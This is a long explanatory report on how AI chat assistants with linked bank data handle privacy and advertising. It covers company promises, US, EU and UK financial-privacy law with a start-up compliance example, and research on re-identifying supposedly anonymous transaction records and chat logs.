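OpenAI also doesn't say whether it uses synced transactions that never come up in a chat to choose ads. The ads page does not list them as a signal, which is some evidence that it doesn't. However, the privacy policy counts data from connected services as personal data and lets OpenAI use personal data to personalise ads for Free and Go users. The ads page's phrase "select signals from your broader ChatGPT experience" could also include them. This does not show that OpenAI uses bank transactions to choose ads, but OpenAI has not ruled it out in the places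 where a user would look.

If Dana is on the Free plan, she can turn off ad personalisation, which should stop the service from using her past chats and memory to choose ads. The service would still use her current conversation. To avoid any ads based on her finances, she needs an ad-free option.

### What Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have promised

Anthropic made a simpler promise in a campaign around the Super Bowl in February 2026, which used the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026). Without ads in Claude, Anthropic has no need to match conversations with advertisers, so this promise excludes a practice that "we do not sell" allows. But it is a slogan, with no stated duration or definition.

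It also leaves open how Anthropic advertises Claude on other sites. In an older version of its *Privacy Policy*, from when it trained only on chats that users had opted in, Anthropic said that it did not sell personal data as the law defines it, and that users could opt out if it shared their data "in the future" for targeted advertising of its own products. Anthropic could share data this way and still keep Claude free of ads.

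Meta's promise never to sell users' information still allows it to use that information for advertising. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example that a chat about hiking could lead to ads for hiking boots. It said it would not target ads using conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics, but its list did not include money. Users could adjust their ad preferences but had no setting to keep AI conversations from being used to select ads. The plan initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

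Microsoft makes a more specific commitment, in a clause that ConductAtlas quotes, not to target ads to people using what they write in email or chat, or their documents and other personal files. This limits Microsoft's own use of the data as well as its disclosures. A Copilot user would still need to check whether "chat" includes conversations with an AI assistant, since the clause lists chat beside video calls and voicemail.

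### Common phrases in privacy policies

The table assumes that the company uses "sell" and "share" as California law defines them and keeps its promise. "Permits" means that the phrase alone does not prohibit a practice, though another clause or a law might.

| Phrase | What it permits | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not sell your personal data" | Sharing for advertising if the company gets nothing of value for the data; disclosure to service providers; choosing ads from the user's own data | Exchanging personal data for money or anything else of value |
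| "We do not sell or share your personal data" | Disclosure to service providers; choosing ads inside the product from chats held by the company | Sale, and disclosure to third parties for advertising based on activity across different companies' services |
| "We never sell your data to advertisers" | Sale to a buyer that is not an advertiser; using the data to place advertisers' ads | Sale to advertisers |
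| "We do not share your conversations with advertisers" | Choosing ads from conversations; sharing email addresses, device identifiers or account activity | Giving advertisers the conversations |
| "We share limited data with select marketing partners" | Sharing identifiers and account facts; adding partners or types of data later | Very little, unless the company lists the data and the partners |
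| "We disclose data to service providers on our instructions" | Access by hosting, support, labelling and other contractors | Contractors using the data for their own purposes |
| "We use your data to personalise your experience" | Recommendations, memory and, if the policy defines the experience broadly, ads | Nothing specific |
| "We do not use your chats or files to target ads" | Ads based on location, purchases or other data; training on the chats | Choosing ads from the contents of chats and files |
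| "Our product has no ads" | Using customer data to advertise the product elsewhere; other secondary uses | Ads inside the product |
| "We may share aggregated or de-identified data" | Giving or selling data that the company has classed as no longer identifying anyone | Using this clause to disclose data that still identifies people |
| "We may transfer data in a merger or bankruptcy" | Passing the records to a new owner, and disclosing them to prospective buyers beforehand | Nothing specific |

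## What the law requires of a company that holds this data

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the duties of a company that holds Dana's records depend on what each record is, where it came from and what the company does with it. The company should first classify its data, then find the laws that apply, and then list its duties.

### Classifying the data

| Dana's record | Legal class | Why the class matters |
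|---|---|---|
| Linked transactions and balances | Nonpublic personal information under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Limits on disclosure and reuse |
| "Can I afford to quit in March?" | The same class if the assistant's operator is a financial institution; otherwise personal information under state law | Decides whether she has a legal right to delete it |
| Experian credit report | Consumer report | The company needs a purpose that credit-reporting law permits |
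| Migraine medication | Health data, which many state laws and European law treat as sensitive | Often requires consent |
| Card number and security code typed into a chat | Cardholder data under the payment card industry's own security standard | The company should avoid holding it |

OpenAI's *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* tells users not to enter card numbers, security codes or PINs in ChatGPT. Some users will enter them anyway, so a company also needs a way to find and remove this data.

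### Finding the laws that apply

| Law | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, privacy provisions | Financial institutions, and companies that receive data from them | In force |
| Safeguards Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Financial institutions that no other regulator supervises under the Act, which excludes banks | In force, with a breach-reporting duty since May 2024 |
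| Open-banking rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), under section 1033 | Banks, and companies that fetch bank data with a customer's permission | Final since 2024, but a court has barred the CFPB from enforcing it |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Credit bureaus, and companies that use or supply their data | In force |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Most companies other than banks | In force |
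| State privacy laws | Companies above size or activity thresholds | In force in the 19 states that OpenAI lists |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version | Companies that offer services to people in the EU or UK | In force; Parliament amended the UK version in 2025 |
| EU and UK payment-services rules | Companies that fetch payment-account data there | In force; the EU has agreed on a replacement that does not yet apply |

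### Who counts as a financial institution

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 defines "financial institution" to include many companies other than banks. According to the eCFR's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2026), the government's online text of the Safeguards Rule, a company qualifies if its business is an activity that banking law treats as financial, or if it is "significantly engaged" in one. The examples include mortgage brokers, tax preparers, credit counsellors and car dealers that lease cars for more than 90 days.

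A budgeting app almost certainly qualifies. The eCFR's *List of permissible nonbanking activities* (2026), which supplies most of the relevant activities, includes acting as a financial adviser "to any person" and storing or processing financial data. When the FTC issued its first privacy rule under the Act in 2000, it gave the example of an internet company that gathers a person's accounts on one website. Under the FTC's guide for businesses, whether a company meets the definition depends on what it does, so it cannot avoid the definition by describing itself differently.

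### Whether the Act covers a general AI assistant

It is harder to say whether the Act covers ChatGPT, because people also use it to write code and plan holidays. The argument for coverage rests on the Finances feature, which gathers a user's accounts on a dashboard, suggests how to pay off debt and estimates tax. The list of financial activities includes tax planning as well as tax preparation, so Tax Checkup doesn't have to file returns to count. The Act also applies when software does the work. In 2017 the FTC brought a case under it against TaxSlayer, an online tax service, after hackers got into nearly 9,000 accounts.

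OpenAI's plans with Intuit would strengthen the case that it is a financial institution. The Safeguards Rule counts "finders", companies that bring buyers and sellers together, as financial institutions. A chatbot that recommends a credit card and submits the application looks a lot like a finder, or even a loan broker.

The main argument against coverage is that finance may be too small a part of OpenAI's business. The eCFR text gives examples of "significantly engaged" but no percentage. A grocery store that cashes cheques for its shoppers is not a financial institution, but a retailer that issues its own credit card is, even though it mainly sells goods. A car dealer that leases cars is a financial institution "with respect to its leasing business", which suggests the Act can cover one part of a company.

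OpenAI also says that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, a registered investment adviser or a tax preparer, and that its answers are for information and planning only. A fiduciary must put the client's interests first. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* notes that a human financial adviser has this duty and ChatGPT does not. But the Act's definition doesn't depend on this duty, and the list of financial activities even includes educational materials about managing one's own money.

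It is also unclear whether the Safeguards Rule covers free users. The rule protects information about "customers", who have a continuing relationship with the company, and its example for financial advice is a person who pays a fee. Dana might not fit that example on the Free plan, but the examples don't limit the definition, and her account keeps syncing month after month, which looks like a continuing relationship. The rule also protects information that other institutions have passed on about their own customers, and Dana is a customer of her bank.

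Finances seems closer to the retailer's credit card than to the grocery store's cheque cashing, because it is a named product with its own dashboard, data suppliers and settings. The Act probably covers that feature but not all of ChatGPT. Neither OpenAI's finance help page nor its privacy policy mentions the Act, and the FTC's guide doesn't discuss AI assistants. American Banker's launch article, *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, reports that by press time OpenAI had not answered a question about how it stores and secures financial data.

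OpenAI promises "commercially reasonable" security, but the Safeguards Rule would require specific measures if it covered the company. One is multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, for "any individual" who accesses a system holding customer information. Taken literally, "any individual" includes users. OpenAI makes this optional for users, and a covered company that did the same would need its security chief to approve an equivalent control in writing.

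The rule also requires a company to dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve that customer, unless it has a legitimate reason to keep it. OpenAI's policy sets no such deadline. If Dana abandoned her account today, a covered operator would need a legitimate reason to keep her finance chats after December 2028.

### What the Act limits

Nonpublic personal information includes anything a person provides to get a financial product or service, and anything the company obtains while providing it. If the assistant's operator is a financial institution, Dana's remarks about her manager and her husband count, because she made them while asking for financial advice. The fact that she is a customer also counts. The definition excludes aggregate information and data without personal identifiers.

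A financial institution must give its customers a privacy notice. It must also let them opt out before it discloses their information to unaffiliated companies, as the FTC's *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* explains. Thirty days is usually long enough for customers to respond. If a customer ignores the notice, the company may sell their information, as long as the notice described the disclosure and no other law forbids it. California's Financial Information Privacy Act is stricter and generally requires the customer's written consent before such a disclosure.

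Even after a customer opts out, a company can send their data to a vendor that processes transactions, to a fraud investigator, or to anyone else at the customer's request. The opt-out also doesn't cover the company's own use of the data, such as choosing ads or training a model.

The limit on reuse may matter more for AI assistants, because it applies to recipients that aren't financial institutions. Under the CFPB's Regulation P, which implements the privacy provisions, a company that receives bank data through one of the exceptions may use it only for the activity the exception covers. Dana's bank releases her transactions at her request so that she can get help with her budget. Budget advice clearly fits that purpose, but training a general-purpose model on the transactions fits it much less well.

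The company can argue that Dana agreed to training when she accepted its terms, so training is part of what she asked for. This argument is weak if the only mention of training was deep in a policy she never opened. The company can also argue that the bank disclosed nothing if an aggregator signed in with her password and copied the data. That depends on how the aggregator connects to each bank, so the reuse limit could apply to one of Dana's accounts and not to another.

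Congress may also limit how the company itself uses this information. In March, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) published a draft bill that would let financial institutions collect, use, keep or disclose it only to the extent necessary for permitted purposes. The committee's April version delays that section until two years after enactment, so it could not take effect before 2028.

### How state laws fit with the federal Act

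State privacy laws give people rights that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act lacks, including the rights to access and delete their data. But most of these laws exempt either the whole financial institution, as Virginia's does, or only the information that the federal Act covers, as California's does.

Suppose Dana lives in Virginia. If her assistant's operator is a financial institution, the Safeguards Rule protects her, but she has no right under the state's privacy law to make the company delete anything. Otherwise she has that right, but the Safeguards Rule does not apply. A company could benefit from arguing that the federal Act covers it, because its non-financial data might then escape Virginia's law too.

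In California, which law applies depends on the type of data. Dana's bank transactions could fall under the federal Act while her holiday plans fall under the state's privacy law, and one conversation log can contain both. A company is unlikely to separate them sentence by sentence, so the practical course is to offer deletion of the whole log. California also lets people sue over some data breaches even when the federal Act covers the data.

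Several states have narrowed their exemptions. Connecticut replaced its exemption for whole institutions with one for data, according to Orrick's *Where is the GLBA Entity-Level Exemption?* (2025). The law firm adds that Connecticut's law applies to companies that handle the personal data of 35,000 or more residents a year. The law can also apply to a smaller company if it handles sensitive data.

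The plaintiff in a class action against Yodlee, a data aggregator, alleged that the company stored copies of people's bank logins, kept extracting their data after they disconnected, and sold it. JD Supra explains that the case raised the question of whether Yodlee was a financial institution under federal law or came under California's privacy law. The case shows why a company should determine which privacy laws apply to it before it is sued.

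### The open-banking rule and its limits on secondary use

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, gives people a right to electronic copies of their financial data. The CFPB issued a detailed rule in October 2024. Its *Executive Summary of the Personal Financial Data Rights Rule* (2024) explains that banks and other data providers would have to make the data available to customers and to companies they authorise.

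The rule allowed those companies to collect, use and keep the data only as reasonably necessary for the product the customer had requested. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data did not count as necessary, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Section 1033 Rule on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024). A company would need a separate authorisation to do any of these. Companies would also have to ask customers to renew their permission every year.

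The law firm Cooley notes that the rule would have required even a company outside the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act to follow the Safeguards Rule for the data it fetched, so ChatGPT's status under the Act would not have mattered for security. But none of this would have protected what Dana typed, including her plan to quit and her reasons, because the limits applied only to data from her bank.

Banks challenged the rule in court, and the CFPB reopened it. In its 2025 notice, *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration*, the agency asked about privacy and security, who may request data on a customer's behalf, and whether banks may charge for providing it. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, had no effect because a federal court had barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule during this review (Cozen O'Connor, *Section 1033 Compliance Date*, 2026).

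In August 2026 the CFPB sent a new proposal, not yet public, to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). A proposal must go through public comment before it can become final, so people can't count on the 2024 limits to protect bank data in an AI assistant now. The limits are still a good standard for a company to adopt voluntarily.

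### When credit reports are involved

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies to the Experian connection in ChatGPT. Experian may release Dana's report only on grounds listed in the Act, one of which is her written instruction. A company that receives the report should keep to what she authorised. Her agreement to let an assistant explain her score would not cover passing the report to a landlord.

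The Act can also apply to a company that has never bought a credit report. A company becomes a consumer reporting agency if it regularly assembles information about people, for a fee, to supply it to others who decide on their credit, insurance or employment. Suppose an assistant's operator sold lenders a list of users who planned to quit their jobs. The list would bear on whether those people could repay a loan, so the operator would probably be a consumer reporting agency. It would have to check that each buyer had a permitted purpose, follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and investigate disputes. Plaid supplies reports to lenders through Plaid Check, a separate consumer reporting agency.

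Accuracy would be a serious problem for decision data. Dana decided to wait until July, so a record that she is quitting in March is already wrong. Under the Act, she could dispute it with the agency. She can also dispute errors in her Experian file, but OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot do this for her.

### What happens when a company breaks its promise

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Section 5 applies to OpenAI whether or not it is a financial institution. Three settlements show how the FTC has used Section 5.

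In 2018, the FTC alleged that the payment app Venmo had made misleading claims about privacy and security and had broken the Gramm-Leach-Bliley rules on both. Venmo had told users that they could keep their transactions private, but they had to change a second setting to do so. It had also advertised "bank-grade" security. Venmo's owner, PayPal, paid no fine but agreed to stop making misleading claims and to have an outside assessor check its compliance every two years for ten years.

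BetterHelp, an online counselling service, promised to keep clients' health information private. In 2023, the FTC said that it had given their email addresses and other details to companies such as Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. BetterHelp hashed some of the addresses first, but it knew that Facebook could match them to its users. The company paid $7.8 million and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising. OpenAI also gives marketing partners hashed email addresses, but it discloses this and offers an opt-out.

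Avast sold antivirus software that it said would protect people from online tracking. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had collected users' browsing histories and sold them through a subsidiary to more than 100 companies. Avast had told users that it would share their data only in anonymous and aggregate form, but the records included an identifier for each browser. Avast paid $16.5 million and had to delete the data and any products or algorithms built from it.

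The Avast case most closely resembles a sale of decision data, because the company relied on the word "anonymous" while selling records that were separated by person.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, although it can seek penalties if the company later violates a settlement. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away one of the FTC's main ways of getting refunds for consumers. The FTC generally acts after something has gone wrong, and American Banker's *What the CFPB's open banking rule will do to data privacy, security* contrasts this with banks, whose regulators examine them in advance.

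Private lawsuits can fill part of the gap. In 2021, Plaid settled a class action for $58 million. The plaintiffs said it had collected their bank logins and data without proper notice, even though its privacy policy described the practice. Nixon Peabody's *Fintech services provider Plaid Inc. reaches settlement in class action* (2021) gives an estimate of 98 million affected people, or about 59 cents each before legal costs. Plaid also agreed to explain its role more clearly when people link accounts and to store fewer kinds of data, which was probably worth more to users than the money.

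### What changes in the EU and the UK

A company that offers a money assistant in Europe needs a legal basis under the GDPR for each thing it does with personal data. A contract with the user can justify reading transactions to answer a budgeting question, but it would rarely justify using them for ads or model training. For those uses, the company would need consent or another basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the user. Plaid's *End User Privacy Policy* (2025) has a separate section on its legal bases for users in Europe.

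Three other GDPR principles apply directly to an AI money assistant:

- **Purpose limitation.** A company that collected data for one purpose cannot use it for an incompatible one. Selling budgeting records to a lender would be hard to reconcile with budgeting.
- **Minimisation.** The company may collect only what it needs. To work out how long Dana's savings would last, an assistant needs her monthly totals but not the name of her pharmacy.
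- **Erasure.** Users can ask a company to delete their data, and it normally has one month to respond. It can refuse in some cases, for example if another law requires it to keep the record.

A company needs stronger legal grounds to use health data, usually explicit consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned in 2020 that bank transactions can reveal health data. It also discussed "silent parties", people who appear in someone else's transactions without having agreed to anything. Dana's husband could be one of them.

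European payment rules are stricter than anything now enforceable in the United States. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a company that reads payment accounts for customers must register with a financial regulator. Article 67 forbids the company to use, access or store the data for anything except the account information service the user explicitly requested. The UK has a similar rule in its Payment Services Regulations 2017. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace much of the directive, but its transition period runs past the end of 2026.

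### A ten-person start-up with 50,000 users

Suppose a budgeting start-up has ten employees and 50,000 users, all in the United States. Each user pays $5 a month, so the company takes in $3 million a year. It fetches transactions through Plaid, sends users' questions to an AI company's model, and stores the conversations with a cloud provider. It doesn't use credit reports or sell data.

The start-up gives financial advice and processes financial data, so it is a financial institution and the Safeguards Rule applies. California's privacy law probably doesn't apply, because it covers companies that meet a revenue threshold above $26 million, buy, sell or share data about at least 100,000 people or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing data. In states with lower thresholds, the exemptions for financial data would cover most of the start-up's records, but information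 about website visitors who never sign up could still fall under state law.

The Safeguards Rule makes few exceptions for small companies. Those with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers can skip the written risk assessment, the schedule of security tests, the incident response plan and the annual report to the board. The start-up has information on ten times that many, so it must do all four. Former users count toward the 5,000 if the company still holds their records.

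| Duty | What the start-up has to do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Give each customer a privacy notice at sign-up that covers bank data and conversations; offer an opt-out before any disclosure that requires one | Gramm-Leach-Bliley privacy provisions |
| Limited use | Use linked data for budgeting; ask separately before using it for training or ads | Reuse limit; FTC Act if it has made promises |
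| Access control | Give each employee only the access their job requires; use multi-factor authentication; log who opens what | Safeguards Rule |
| Security | Put one qualified person in charge; write a risk assessment; encrypt data in storage and in transit; train staff | Safeguards Rule |
| Testing | Monitor systems continuously, or run a penetration test every year and vulnerability scans at least every six months | Safeguards Rule |
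| Deletion | Dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, with limited exceptions | Safeguards Rule |
| Vendor contracts | Choose capable vendors, require safeguards by contract and reassess them periodically | Safeguards Rule |
| Breach notice | Report to the FTC within 30 days if a breach involves at least 500 consumers; check state laws on telling users | Safeguards Rule; state breach laws |

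The qualified person can be one of the ten employees or an outside contractor. If the start-up hires a contractor, it stays responsible for compliance and must assign a senior employee to supervise the contractor. The qualified person must report in writing at least once a year to the board or, if there isn't one, to a senior officer.

The start-up should write its notice from the data inventory, not from another company's policy. Banks have had trouble keeping their notices consistent. In *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, Xian, Tran and colleagues examined 2,073 US banks, which must provide a standard two-page notice under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Data sharing through the banks' websites and apps now requires further notices and opt-outs. A ten-person company can avoid much of this inconsistency by keeping one list of what it discloses and using it for every notice.

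Vendor contracts deserve the most attention because a user's question leaves the company's systems when it is sent to the AI model. OpenAI's consumer privacy policy would not apply to that question, so the contract should state whether the AI company can train on the questions, how long it keeps them and how quickly it must report a breach. In 2020 the FTC brought a case against Ascension, a mortgage data company, alleging that it had failed to check the security of a vendor that left information about more than 60,000 people on an unprotected server.

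The start-up needs a start date for the two-year deletion period. If a user last opens the app on 5 December 2026 and the company then stops using their data to serve them, it should delete their records by 5 December 2028. An account that keeps syncing in the background could postpone deletion indefinitely, so the company should disconnect inactive accounts after a few months.

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 an engineer finds that a contractor has opened the unencrypted conversations of 600 users without permission. Under the eCFR text, unauthorised access counts as acquiring the data unless the company has reliable evidence that the data wasn't acquired. Because more than 500 people are affected, the company must report to the FTC as soon as possible, and by 4 January 2027 at the latest. If the contractor had seen only encrypted files and never had the key, the company would not have to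 report it under this rule.

The Safeguards Rule does not require the company to tell the 600 users. State breach laws require companies to notify users, but many apply only when a name appears with particular details, such as a Social Security number or an account number and its access code. A conversation about leaving a job may contain none of these. The start-up could therefore have to tell the FTC that a stranger had read Dana's plans, but have no clear legal duty to tell Dana. It should promise in its own policy to notify her.

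## Testing whether removing names makes records anonymous

Many of these duties apply only to data that identifies someone, so a company has an incentive to delete the names and call the rest anonymous. Whether the records are actually anonymous depends on what else they contain, who will receive them and what the recipients already know.

A direct identifier, such as a name, an email address or an account number, points to one person by itself. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) defines a quasi-identifier as information that an outsider could plausibly have and that helps identify someone when combined with other facts. Dana's employer, her ZIP code, the month she came back from medical leave and the pharmacy she visited on 24 November are all quasi-identifiers. Many people share each of these facts,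 but Dana may be the only person with all four.

In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used the ZIP code, date of birth and gender of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, to find his medical records in a dataset without names. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* later estimated a 77% chance that this match was correct. If the records had also listed his number of children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

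### Three ways anonymity fails

European regulators divide the question of whether records are anonymous into three tests. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a draft. They were open for public comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

A dataset fails the isolation test if it contains a combination of values that belongs to only one person. Suppose Dana is the only hospital laboratory worker in an assistant's decision data who returned from medical leave and asked about quitting in March. If the operator releases the data without names, a colleague who reads Dana's row will probably recognise who it describes.

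According to William Fry's summary, *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, a dataset fails the linkage test if someone can connect a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset. The pharmacy's loyalty programme might hold Dana's name next to a payment of $46.20 on 24 November. A buyer with both files could match the two payments and attach her name to everything else in her row.

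Inference can reveal something about a person even when nobody knows which row is theirs. If the file has 12 rows from Dana's laboratory and all 12 people asked about quitting, her manager learns that Dana did.

A dataset that passes all three tests is anonymous under the draft. If it fails any of them, the company must look further, because a unique row does no harm if nobody can connect it to a person. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero. The EDPB counts a person as identified, even without a name, if someone can tell them apart from others and treat them differently.

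### Why a hashed email address is still a pseudonym

Some companies replace each email address with its hash and call the result anonymous. This is pseudonymisation, because the hash links all of a person's rows as well as their name would. Anyone who knows the person's address can hash it and find those rows. An advertising partner can match the hashed addresses it gets from OpenAI in the same way. Someone who doesn't know the address can hash a long list of addresses and see which hashes appear in the file. A computer can hash a billion addresses in minutes.

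A company can mix a secret key into the calculation so that outsiders cannot repeat it. But the company still can, and the code still links each person's rows. European Law Blog's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* notes that pseudonyms can even make linking easier.

In its draft, the EDPB gives the example of websites that send an advertising company a code derived from each visitor's device. The visitors are identifiable to the company because it uses the code to follow them between sites and choose their ads, even though it receives no names, email addresses or IP addresses. The EDPB also tells companies not to use words like "anonymous" or "de-identified" for data about people who are still identifiable.

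In 2006, AOL released about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, with a code in place of each user's identity. Because the code kept each person's searches together, journalists could identify one woman from her search history.

### How many purchases it takes to single someone out

Suppose a company releases the card records of 1,000,000 people, with a code for each person. Someone looking for Dana's records knows the shop and day of a few of her purchases. Assume that for each of these purchases, 1 person in 200 bought something at the same shop that day.

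| Purchases known | Calculation | Expected number of other people who match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 ÷ 200 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 ÷ 200² | 25 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 ÷ 200³ | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 ÷ 200⁴ | 0.0006 |

With three purchases, the expected number of other people who match is 0.125, so there is about an 88% chance that Dana's code is the only one left.

The calculation assumes that the purchases are independent, meaning that people who made one are no more likely than anyone else to have made the others. But Dana's colleagues eat at the same hospital café and use the same pharmacy, so they are more likely to share several of her purchases. If 1 in 200 of the 1,000,000 people made her first purchase, 1 in 20 of those also made the second, and 1 in 20 of those made the third, then 1,000,000 ÷ 200 ÷ 20 ÷ 20 = 12.5 other people match. Her husband might match on every Saturday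 purchase, because they shop together.

Shops also differ in size. Perhaps 1 person in 50 visits the largest supermarket on a Saturday, but only 1 in 20,000 visits a small bookshop. Knowing about one trip to the bookshop would narrow a million people down to 50. The number of purchases needed to identify someone therefore depends on which purchases are known, and a company has to measure it on real records.

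### What the 2015 card study measured

De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, tested whether removing names makes card records anonymous, using three months of records for 1.1 million people in an unnamed developed country. The data covered 10,000 shops and gave the shop, day and price of each payment, without names or account numbers. The researchers picked purchases at random from a person's records and counted how many people in the dataset had made all of them.

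Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of people. A calculation that treats purchases as independent, with each matching 1 person in 200, would have predicted more than 99.9%. Some of the remaining people probably couldn't be singled out because they used popular shops and had routines in common with others.

Adding a rough price, such as "between $5 and $16" for a payment of $15.13, raised the share of unique people by 22% on average. Most of that gain must come from cases where the searcher knows fewer than four purchases, because 90% of people are already unique with four.

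The researchers also tried making the data less precise. They grouped shops into clusters of 350, replaced each purchase date with a 15-day window and used rough prices. Four purchases then singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%. A data buyer that already holds a customer's shopping history could easily know ten of that customer's purchases.

Four purchases were enough to single out 93% of women and 89% of men. The figures were 93% for people with high incomes and 88% for those with low incomes. *Unique in the shopping mall* links these differences mainly to how people divide their time between shops.

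### The objections and the reply

In a letter published in *Science* with *A new privacy debate* (2015), Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues objected that the study had not linked any record to a named person. The study assumed that an intruder could learn where and when a target shopped, but did not show how often this is possible. They also pointed out that the 1.1 million people in the data were probably a small part of the country's population, so a person who was unique in the data might match someone outside it. The data also left out cash payments and other banks' cards.

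IAPP's *On re-identification not really unique in the shopping mall* tested the objection about population size with a simulation of 22 million people and a 5% sample. It found that 90% of the people in the sample could be unique within it even if less than 1% of the population was unique. But everyone in the simulated population was either unique or had exactly one double. If everyone has one double, a 5% sample will miss the double 95% of the time, so nearly everyone in the sample looks unique. An intruder who found a single match in that sample would still be right about half the time, or every time if they already knew that the target was in the sample.

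De Montjoye and Pentland made a similar point in their reply, published with the letter. In their example, a bank shares its customers' records with a retailer, which can use its own loyalty data to find a customer and then see all of that person's other purchases. They added that people reveal where they shop through receipts, check-ins and phone apps, and that an intruder needs just a few more purchases to identify someone who sometimes pays cash.

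The critics are right that the 90% figure measures uniqueness and doesn't predict how many people a buyer would name. But the study's assumption about outside knowledge is realistic for many likely buyers of financial data, such as lenders and retailers, because they already hold names alongside matching payments.

A second dispute was about whether better methods could prevent reidentification. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, argued that the card study had blurred its data badly because it used fixed ranges that ignored how the values were distributed. They couldn't get the card records, so they used 3,985,166 hospital discharges from California. After they filled in values that the state had masked, almost 75% of the records had a unique combination of facts such as age, ZIP code, hospital and length of stay. Even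 the coarsest fixed ranges left 51 unique records. When they grouped similar records and blurred each group only as much as needed to make its records match, none were unique.

De Montjoye and Pentland answered in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"* (2016) that the method fails on data with many details per person. The hospital data had nine identifying facts per record and no code connecting a patient's visits, while card records can have hundreds of payments under one code. Blurring those payments until several people share the same full sequence would destroy most of the data's value.

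Buyers of decision data want to see what the same person asked, was told and chose, but the code that connects those events also makes the person easier to find. Another limit, which Sánchez and colleagues describe, is that everyone in a group can share the same secret. In one of their examples, all three patients in a group had cancer, so knowing that someone was in the group would reveal their diagnosis.

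### Later work on transactions and movements

Few researchers can get card records, so some of the later evidence comes from similar data, such as location records. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* addresses the objection about population size, finding that people remain easy to single out by their movements even in very large datasets. Its lowest estimate of the re-identification risk was 22%, while the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts 5%.

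*How Tough Is Location Anonymization* (2025) examined the movements of 100,000 people in Japan. Knowing one place and time was enough to single out about 13% of them, and knowing two was enough for about 97%. Every payment in a shop also records a place and a time, but movements recorded throughout the day contain more detail than card payments do, so these rates are probably too high for purchases alone.

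Companies can be re-identified too. *A novel reconstruction attack on foreign-trade official statistics* (2022) describes how Brazil's published trade tables can help connect a nameless import record to the company behind it. In the paper's example, a guess at the importer without those tables had a 1 in 18,430 chance of being right. A company that sells nameless records and publishes totals from them should test the records and totals together.

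### What a model can infer from a conversation log

Free text is harder to make anonymous than a table of payments because a quasi-identifier can appear in any sentence. Suppose that among 1,000,000 users of an assistant, 1 in 500 works in a hospital laboratory, 1 in 100 came back from medical leave this year and 1 in 50 takes migraine medication. If these facts are independent, an average of only 0.4 other users would match Dana on all three. None of these facts is a name or number that a filter would normally look for.

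In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested what personal details can still be inferred from chat logs after users' direct statements about themselves are removed. They used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, apparently the group whose memories Zaman and Hoque examined. They had the language model Llama 3.3 70B remove messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, and then guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

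The study reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A group's F1 score combines the share of the model's guesses for that group that are correct with the share of the group's members that the model identifies. The weighted version averages these scores across groups, counting larger groups more. One baseline always guessed the largest group, and the other was a conventional statistical model.

| Trait | Language model | Statistical model | Always guessing the largest group |
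|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The country result is strong, but country was sometimes easy to infer because Portuguese messages suggest Brazil and the filter's instructions didn't cover places. For age, the language model did little better than the statistical one.

The model made more errors for some groups than for others. It identified only half of the women, partly because it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It also missed almost half of the Pakistani users and identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. The researchers also tested predictions of income bracket for 212 Indian users, and the score from ChatGPT histories was 0.56.

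The participants were younger and more comfortable with technology than the general populations of their countries, so the exact scores may not apply to other users. Llama 3.3 is also much less capable than the best models of December 2026, which could probably infer more.

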